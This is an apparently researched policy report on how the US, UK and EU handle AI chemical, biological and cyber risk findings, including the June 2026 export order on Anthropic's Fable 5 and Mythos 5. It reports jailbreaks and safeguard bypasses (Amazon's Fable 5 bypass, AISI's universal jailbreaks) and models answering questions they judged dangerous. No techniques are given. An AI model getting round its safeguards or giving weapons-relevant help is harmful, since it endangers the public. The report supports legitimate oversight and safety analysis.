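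DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and people with doctorates reviewed them. Most are realistic questions that could help either a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm, whereas earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

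Scale also tested whether models can identify dangerous questions. A cautious model should refuse more often as a question's danger rises and its benefit falls, but Sehwag's team did not find this pattern. The models often rated a question's danger differently from the experts, and they usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. This finding should worry developers more than the accuracy scores do, because it suggests that a model's own judgement is a poor safeguard.

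Scale overstates what the benchmark does when it describes it as a way to measure uplift. The accuracy scores come from models working alone, so they do not show how much a novice gains. A model that scores 67% could give a novice a large uplift or almost none, depending on how easily the novice could find the same answers online.

DualChem shows that the halt was not a general ban on publishing chemical weapons research connected with CAISI. CAISI experts had helped shape the test, so officials could at least have argued that the government had a stake in it and tried to stop the release. Scale still published the results and discussed them with reporters. Two days later, the government refused to release a single page about its cyber framework.

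DualChem is a weaker counterexample to the halt on CAISI's own assessments, because Scale published it as a private company under an agreement that predated the halt by more than a year. The test questions also stay private. Officials may see a difference between a new measuring tool and an official verdict on a named American model, particularly if the verdict could move markets or embarrass someone. Fenkell would not give details of any other work with the unit, so DualChem may be an exception.

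Still, officials would probably not have allowed this finding to become public if they had believed that every finding about AI and chemical weapons had to be secret.

### A new name and an informal line to the White House

By the time Scale published DualChem, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because Trump prefers the phrase “super intelligence”. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that he had ordered federal agencies to use it in place of “artificial intelligence”. The new name did not in itself change what the unit tests or whom it answers to.

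On 8 November, the Associated Press cited two former officials who said the unit's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office that the article does not name. CAISSI formally remains part of the Commerce Department. The director who replaced the former Anthropic researcher resigned after a few months. CAISSI has had no permanent leader since then, so the head of NIST is also its acting director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

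Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters hope that being closer to the president will bring the unit more attention and money. Both could happen. The unit has no permanent director and a small budget, so it is badly placed to resist pressure but also needs a powerful ally.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, sees a wider move towards treating model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy. He points to the people Trump has put in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton could classify CAISSI's test results himself, though there is no evidence that he has.

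The informal arrangement could also make results easier to withhold without classifying them. The government has already cited Exemption 5, which protects presidential communications and internal advice, to withhold its draft AI order. If CAISSI's staff present their conclusions to the White House as advice, government lawyers could try the same argument. It would be less convincing for the underlying test data, because sending data to the White House does not turn them into advice.

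The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the unit. Since then, there appears to have been no formal transfer out of the Commerce Department and no decision to resume public reports.

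## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had published its biological findings about the same models three days earlier, which makes this order the obvious case to examine for a link between such findings and state control.

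### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government several times that the release was coming, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

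Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required a licence “until further notice” for sending either model to any other country or providing it to any “foreign person”, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

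On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that more than 100 institutions were approved and that Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on which other partners could receive Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a licence.

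### Stated and reported reasons

Anthropic wrote on 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Reuters later saw a copy and reported, in a story carried by the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that Lutnick had cited the risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models. The two accounts are compatible because Lutnick named the type of danger that the regulation covers but did not explain what foreign spies could do with the models or how he knew.

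The only sources for the facts behind the letter are interviews and later statements, and these are about hacking. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that could produce a working cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

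Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says Amazon's researchers got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

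If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon had not extracted any ability unique to these models. The bypass might still have been harmful, because a method that works on an easy task might also work on a harder one. Anthropic answered that nobody had yet found a way to defeat the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

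The government gave its fullest public answer in July, when Jeffrey Kessler testified to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. Kessler is the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He said the decision “wasn't based on a phone call” but on “our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model”. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job.

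This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI might have thought that the underlying model was dangerous and that its safeguards were good. But just before the letter, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so outsiders cannot check what it concluded or when. The letter came less than a day after Amazon's call, which was enough time to confirm that the bypass worked but very little to judge how much it mattered.

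### Whether biological findings played a part

There is no public record of an official giving a biological reason for the order, although relevant information was available in the system card and Anthropic's launch announcement. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the models' abilities in both cybersecurity and research biology created a substantial risk of misuse.

Lutnick's choice of legal ground is some evidence that biology was not the reason for the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can also require a licence by letter when an activity may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has used this power fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China. This power would have been the natural choice for a letter about biological or chemical weapons, but Lutnick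 relied on the military intelligence ground instead.

The way the dispute ended is better evidence that officials were concerned about hacking rather than biology. Before the controls ended, the only safeguard change Anthropic announced was the new filter for hacking. When Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, the approved users were organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure and wanted the model for cybersecurity. On 7 August, less than six weeks after the controls ended, Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. If Anthropic had regained its product by calming officials' fears about biology, relaxing the filter so soon would have been reckless unless the officials agreed.

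Officials' work with Anthropic on biology was much less confrontational. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company developed a biology access programme with the US government.

The biological findings might have made some officials more willing to act quickly against the models. Nobody has published evidence of this, and the hacking report is enough to explain the timing.

### The Pentagon dispute as a rival explanation

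Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company had negotiated with the Pentagon for months over military use of Claude, and refused to let it be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, and his officials insisted on the right to use it for every lawful purpose. Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* reports that the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million deal in January 2026. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, in February according to Just Security or in March according to Fortune (2026).

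Anthropic sued in March, and a copy of its complaint posted by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026) lists the Commerce Department among the defendants. Lutnick's department was therefore already in litigation with the company when he wrote his letter.

Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote of Anthropic's expulsion from the Pentagon that “every passing day proves why that was the right move.” No other developer is known to have received such a letter. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) describes “bad blood” between the people involved in both disputes. Lutnick addressed his 30 June letter lifting the controls to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the administration had attacked.

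But several facts fit poorly with a plan for revenge. The alarm came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic did. Three days earlier, officials had let the release go ahead, though they could have objected. Officials say they first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. They lifted the controls after 18 days, while the Pentagon kept its supply chain label in place. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why only Anthropic got a letter.

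The government soon asked OpenAI to accept much the same restriction it had imposed on Anthropic. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying “I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers.”

The hacking report therefore seems to be the main cause. The feud more plausibly explains why the two sides went from a phone call to a legal order in one afternoon, because neither trusted the other's account of the danger. The evidence for this is indirect, and Lutnick has not explained his motives.

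### The legal theory

An *is-informed letter* tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that it could previously make freely. BIS normally changes its controls by publishing rules, but a letter takes effect at once, stays confidential unless somebody releases it, and needs no public comment. To apply one to Anthropic's customers, the department needed an argument with four parts:

1. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department may control technology with both civilian and military uses. It may also place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Lutnick treated the two models as technology of this kind.
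2. Under section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, BIS may require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. It can do this by letter.
3. The deemed export rule extends such controls to foreigners inside the United States, which is how the order could cover an engineer in San Francisco.
4. A person who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received the model's technology.

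Only the last claim makes the order apply to ordinary customers, and it is the weakest. Customers never see the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which giving someone remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and this suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

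Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence based on distillation, the training of a new model on another model's answers. If a rival could copy a model's abilities by collecting enough answers, access might amount to a transfer of the technology. The article rejects this argument by comparison with ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work.

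The comparison is a good reading of the regulations, but it describes the danger less convincingly because distilling a model may be much more practical than reconstructing source code. Congress could reasonably decide to control access to a model for this reason, but BIS would still have trouble justifying that control under the present rules.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written before the letter became public, he called the legal framework plausible on its face. He thought model weights were the clearest example of controlled technology. On that view, the department had a fairly strong case for restricting foreign employees who handle the weights, though this could bar the researchers best able to fix the model.

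He also suggested that individual answers might be exports, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool could qualify. But Lutnick named the models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items they would help with. A ban on all foreign access would also block harmless requests, such as a Canadian asking for help with a cover letter, so the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

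The argument that a model's answers are exports would be easier to make about biology than about hacking, because the Commerce Department already controls some information about producing pathogens and toxins. If a model gave a foreign user such information, it would be clearer what the company had exported. But this argument would justify restricting only those answers, not the whole model.

The order also went far beyond the danger Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet he required a licence for every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. In the government's defence, *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) argues that when a bypass might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical arguments later. That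 is a fair reason to act quickly, but it does not give the department a legal power it lacks.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act might not have worked better. It covers a wider range of dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act bars the government from controlling “informational materials”, which may well include a model's answers.

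The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the US in Washington on 23 June because it had built its product around Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers. The company argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the 2018 Act. The controls ended a week after it sued, and no court appears to have ruled on that argument.

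### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a short-lived BIS rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list. The White House justified it partly by the risk that powerful AI could help adversaries develop weapons of mass destruction, and also cited cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The rule left out open-weight models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says this was because a file cannot be contained once it has been published.

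Accounts differ on when the rule ended. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office in January 2025. The Harvard article cites a Commerce Department press release dated 13 May 2025 that announced the rescission, and Just Security also gives May. The press release is better evidence of what the department did, so May is almost certainly right. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation.

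The announcement may not have removed the rule from the regulations. More than a year later, Mayer Brown and Reddie both said that BIS does not enforce the control on weights, which suggests that the rule was still on the books. For a developer, an unenforced rule differs little in practice from a repealed one, unless a later administration decides to enforce it.

The rule would have given BIS a stronger legal basis for stopping Anthropic from sending its weights abroad. It would not have clearly covered customers who used a model on American servers, so it could not have replaced Lutnick's letter. No other rule restricted weights partly because of weapons of mass destruction. It came before any developer had announced a designation, and the administration abandoned it in the same month that Anthropic announced the first.

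Another rule from January 2025 concerns biology more explicitly. BIS placed controls on certain laboratory instruments, including advanced flow cytometers, which measure individual cells. BIS (2025) warned that biotechnology combined with AI could strengthen the militaries of countries of concern. BioProcess International's *Department of Commerce cracks down on biotechnology exports* quotes the bureau's concern that these countries could use data from the instruments to train AI for military purposes, including “possibly biological weapons”. The rule restricted the equipment that produces the data but not the AI models.

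### Congress and the demand for rules

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), asked for the technical evidence and the names of the model's evaluators. It also asked whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. The members offered to meet in a classified session if the evidence was too sensitive to discuss openly.

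At the July hearing, Kessler said that an is-informed letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications. That may be true of the power to send such letters, but it does not obviously answer the members' question about emerging technologies, which concerned a different part of the law.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, although he expected more rules on frontier models. He also said companies now knew that BIS had “tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models” if they did not follow the supposedly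 voluntary process in Trump's June order.

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models after a third-party assessment. The company complained that Lutnick's order had no published standard and no clear way to comply. This is the most persuasive criticism, because it would hold even if Fable 5 had been as dangerous as Sacks believed.

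### How the order compares with classification

| | Export order of June 2026 | Classification under Obama's order |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have access | US citizens and permanent residents, and foreigners with a licence | People with a clearance who need the information for their work |
| Government stake in the information | Not required | Ownership, production or control |
| Test results already published | Stayed public | Hard to make secret again |
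| Penalties | Criminal and civil penalties for an unlicensed export | Loss of clearance, and prosecution under other laws |
| Duration | Until the department changed its mind, which took 18 days | Ten years by default |

The order left the weights unclassified. Anthropic kept them, and its American employees could keep working with them without a security clearance. Foreigners who could no longer use Mythos 5 could still read its system card, including the biological findings, so the order was probably not meant to keep other governments from learning what the model could do.

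The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but they lost access too because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from other users. If the models had been classified, the government would at least have had a system for checking who could use them.

The partial release on 26 June looked somewhat more like classification, because officials had approved a list of organisations. But foreign employees of those organisations could use Mythos 5, and nobody is reported to have needed a clearance. The government's earliest withheld message about trusted partners dates from the day before Lutnick eased the controls, so it may well concern Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6. If so, the government is now treating some part of the arrangements for access to a model as classified, though not the model itself.

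The settlement could make classification easier in future. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but set no criteria for doing so.

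According to Anthropic's account of the settlement, the company promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can run their own tests. It did not limit this promise to hacking. If government staff use that access to measure how much a model helps with biological weapons, an official can classify the results. Anthropic also promised to give the government its reports on misuse before publishing them. In September, it published biological cases in its report on scientists at state institutions. If it kept its promise, it published them after officials had seen the report.

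## How the United Kingdom and the European Union handle the same findings

American officials restricted two models in June 2026 without publishing their evidence. The United Kingdom tests many of the same companies' models and publishes some of its findings. The European Union requires developers to submit their own results and keeps those results confidential, a different legal status from a state secret.

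### How Britain tests for chemical and biological risk

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its staff include weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, and some come from the intelligence agencies. AISI has no statutory power to demand a model, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

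For its first two years the institute mostly shared its results within government and with the companies. In December 2025 it published AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 models released up to October 2025. The chemical and biological tests become gradually more like real laboratory work:

1. **Questions.** Models answer more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject. People with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models beat the biology experts by up to 60%, which would be a score of about 61%. Chemistry was behind but catching up.
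2. **Design on a computer.** Models assemble the text file for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the pieces in online databases but still had trouble putting them together in the right order.
3. **Protocols.** Models write step-by-step laboratory instructions, which other AI models mark out of ten. A score below five means that something essential is missing. Models first passed in late 2024, and AISI had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the marking.
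4. **Troubleshooting.** Models explain why an experiment went wrong. The best scored almost 90% higher than human experts, whose average was 44% in biology. In mid-2025 models also began to beat experts when the question included a photograph.

These tests measure models working alone. AISI also compared people without a scientific background who wrote a protocol for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is an odds ratio, like the 4.16 in Zhang and colleagues' study, so if 20 in 100 people succeeded with only the internet, about 54 would succeed with the model.

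That is substantial uplift, but on written tasks. AISI is much vaguer about laboratory work. It reports that in its internal studies novices “can succeed at hard wet lab tasks” with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. But AISI gives no success rate for people without AI, and five people in the Cambridge trial finished its core tasks using only the internet. The link between use and success could mean that keener participants asked more questions. AISI hopes to release more of this work. If the unpublished studies include a good control group, British officials may know more about laboratory uplift than anyone who relies on the public trials.

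### What AISI withholds

AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. It also leaves out model names. Its graphs show the best score achieved by each date, and it says it wants to illustrate trends rather than compare particular models or developers.

The lack of model names in AISI's trends report matters more to outsiders than the lack of test questions. AISI tests models against the companies' own risk thresholds, so it may well have a view on whether a given model deserved its designation, but readers of the report cannot learn that view or compare AISI's scores with a developer's. AISI's safeguard results also leave out the names, which customers and officials elsewhere would presumably like to know. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It also compared two leading systems released six months apart, and an expert needed ten minutes to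 get answers about biological misuse from the first and more than seven hours from the second.

AISI probably has unstated practical reasons for this too. Companies that voluntarily supply unreleased models might stop if AISI ranked them in public. AISI also gives them a chance to fix faults first. For instance, Xander Davies's team of testers found a way around the safeguards on a new ChatGPT model in about six hours and reported the result to OpenAI.

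<br>

The institute is much more open about hacking. On 1 December 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats AISI published, including a mistake in its set-up that gave the models a better starting position than intended. An outside expert can use these details to decide how far to discount the result, which isn't possible for a point on an anonymous biology graph.

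AISI also paid for a randomised trial of uplift in hacking, published in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The trial had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Nothing comparable has been published about AISI's laboratory studies. Britain is therefore most secretive about biology, whereas in the United States, officials' concern about hacking led CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The British approach is more useful to defenders, who can use published findings about hacking to repair software.

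On 26 October 2026, AISI published another biological evaluation, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, built with SecureBio. It tests whether a coding agent can use public information to rebuild specialised models whose developers release only partial information, sometimes to limit misuse. If an agent can, withholding the original gives less protection than its developer intended. AISI does not publish its full chemical and biological findings, but shares them directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments.

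Britain doesn't need a special secrecy law to protect these findings. Its lowest security classification, OFFICIAL, applies to nearly all government business, so AISI's unpublished files presumably have at least that status. Officials could raise a particularly hazardous result to SECRET because their own staff produced it.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. Eleven days later the government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab is too large a project to have been a reaction to one speech, but both show that British officials were discussing the danger openly.

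The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) confirms £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from companies. OpenAI's £100 million is in computing and model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic offers up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that none of the companies' share is cash. Credits are worth less to a laboratory than cash because it can spend them only with the company that issued them. They also probably cost that company less than their face value.

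Accounts of the lab's purpose differ slightly. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says the lab is meant to use AI to speed up research on diseases and medicines, and to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The Cabinet Office includes preventing biological threats in the lab's mission, but the first work it lists is detecting new threats early and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Those would help against a natural outbreak as well as an attack, and they remain useful even if a dangerous model has already spread. They do little to stop a model from giving dangerous advice, a task closer to AISI's job. AISI received another £120 million in the same package, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

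The announcement offers “trusted access” to models but sets no rules for classifying or publishing the lab's findings. The lab will be an independent non-profit, with scientific advisers from universities, industry and charities. It will also work with government bodies, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which handles military secrets. The lab could therefore do both open research and classified projects.

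The lab's independence could make it harder to scrutinise. AISI is part of a government department, so people can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, subject to exemptions for national security and commercial interests. The Act may not cover the lab, which is an independent non-profit. The lab will also depend on credits and model access from companies whose products create part of the risk it studies, so it would be an awkward choice to make the final judgement on whether those products are safe.

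*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes Britain's strategy as acting as an "honest broker" on AI, in contrast to the EU's strong regulation. That role requires AI companies to keep talking to Britain, which is consistent with AISI's reluctance to name models.

### Confidential reports under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks that arise from the most capable models and could do widespread harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties began on 2 August 2025, after the release of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. Developers of models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

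A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

The code requires signatories to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk for every model in the group, even if nothing about the model has caused alarm. They must consider whether the model makes an attack easier for more people and whether it increases the damage an attacker could do. The first resembles Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, and the second covers much of CB-2.

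The information reaches the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, in several stages:

1. The developer writes a safety framework that defines its risk levels in advance, and sends it to the AI Office within five business days of adopting it.
2. It tests the model and normally brings in independent evaluators as well.
3. By the time it releases the model, it gives the AI Office a report with the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The outside evaluators' reports go with it.
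4. It keeps the report up to date and notifies the AI Office of serious incidents. If someone steals the weights, it has five days.

The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops a company from sending only its most reassuring transcripts. But if 2% of a model's answers were dangerous, five samples would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

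#### Why confidential does not mean classified

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they receive confidential. It covers trade secrets and source code, as well as public and national security interests. It mentions classified information separately because EU law has a separate system for it. A developer's report arrives without the marking that an official must give a classified document. There are four levels of marking, and readers need a security clearance for all but the lowest. One level is called *Confidentiel UE*, which makes the two systems easy to confuse.

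The main practical difference is that Article 78 binds the people who receive the report, so the developer can still publish its own results or show them to a foreign expert unless another law forbids it. The code requires signatories to publish a summary of the report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. If Commission officials thought a transcript was too dangerous for ordinary handling, they could probably classify their own copy.

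#### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not punish developers for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- demand documents and information;
- test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if necessary with access to the source code;
- require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market;
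- impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A formal request for information from the European Commission must state its legal basis, its purpose, what information the Commission wants and the deadline. The Commission does not have to announce the request, so outsiders may not hear of it, but the developer knows exactly what it has to answer. Anthropic did not know this when Lutnick's letter arrived. The EU could also take a model off the market over a biological finding without making anything secret.

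### Who can check the findings

Suppose that a test shows a new model tripling novices' success in the laboratory. Who learns of it, and who can find a mistake in the test, depends on how the state limits disclosure:

| | State secrecy (US classification) | Selective publication (UK) | Regulatory confidentiality (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the full result | Cleared people who need it for their work | AISI, other officials, the developer and sometimes allies | The developer, its evaluators and the AI Office |
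| What the public sees | Nothing, unless officials release a summary | Perhaps a point on a graph, without the model's name | Perhaps the developer's summary |
| Who can check it | Other cleared officials and some members of Congress | The developer, and allied governments that have the details | The AI Office and experts it appoints |
| Whether the developer can publish its own test | Not if officials have validly classified it | Yes | Yes |

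The EU's arrangement is formally the strongest, because the AI Office can compel answers and repeat a test without the developer's consent. To use those powers well, it needs staff who know enough virology to notice a weak experiment. The UK's AISI has such staff and runs its own tests, but it can't make a company cooperate or act on the results. Classification allows the least outside checking. Under Obama's order, people with authorised access can challenge a decision to classify, but independent scientists who haven't seen a test can't point out flaws in it, such as a control group that was too small.

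Journalists and academics cannot check the full evidence under any of these arrangements. In Britain and the EU, they can at least compare the evidence available to them with what developers publish, and a developer that disagrees with the government's verdict can publicly explain why.

American secrecy could also weaken oversight in the UK and the EU. The EU code lets a developer remove material from its report if national security law requires it, so if US officials classified a biological result, the AI Office might receive a report without it. The AI Office could try to test the model itself, but an export order like the one in June would, on its reported terms, require a licence before any foreign tester could use the model. AISI would face the same restriction, so the two foreign bodies best placed to check an alarming American finding would need US permission to do so.

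## Whether classification could work: open-weight models, research and partial controls

Classifying a model on biological grounds would be worthwhile only if it kept the dangerous ability from others for a useful length of time. That depends largely on open-weight models, because a government cannot recall a file that anyone can download. Its value also depends on who could still test and repair the classified model, and on whether narrower controls would achieve most of the same benefit.

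### How long a secret would last

There is no good published estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology. The most careful measurements are for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, puts the gap there at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI measured the gap by finding a closed model whose scores a new open-weight model matched and counting the months between the two releases.

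The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the two kinds of test behind the range. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a Claude model from the previous November. AISI trusts the second result less because that test used fewer scenarios. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it did not tune them for the tests.

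CAISI tested GLM-5.2 too and also found a lag of about four months in hacking, but the model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. So even for a single model, the lag in one field is a poor guide to the lag in another. (CAISI finished this assessment on 8 July, a month after officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing, so the halt had at least one exception, for a Chinese model.) *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on biosecurity, gives a general lag of roughly three months.

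The evidence about biology is vaguer. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says her team tested a few open-weight models and found them "quite comparable" to frontier models, with safeguards that were trivial and cheap to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

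A better figure would require better testing. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* and found that only one met all the testing standards they propose. Written tests may also be too easy to show the difference. In April 2026, SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-5.5 beat every human expert's score on its question-based biology tests.

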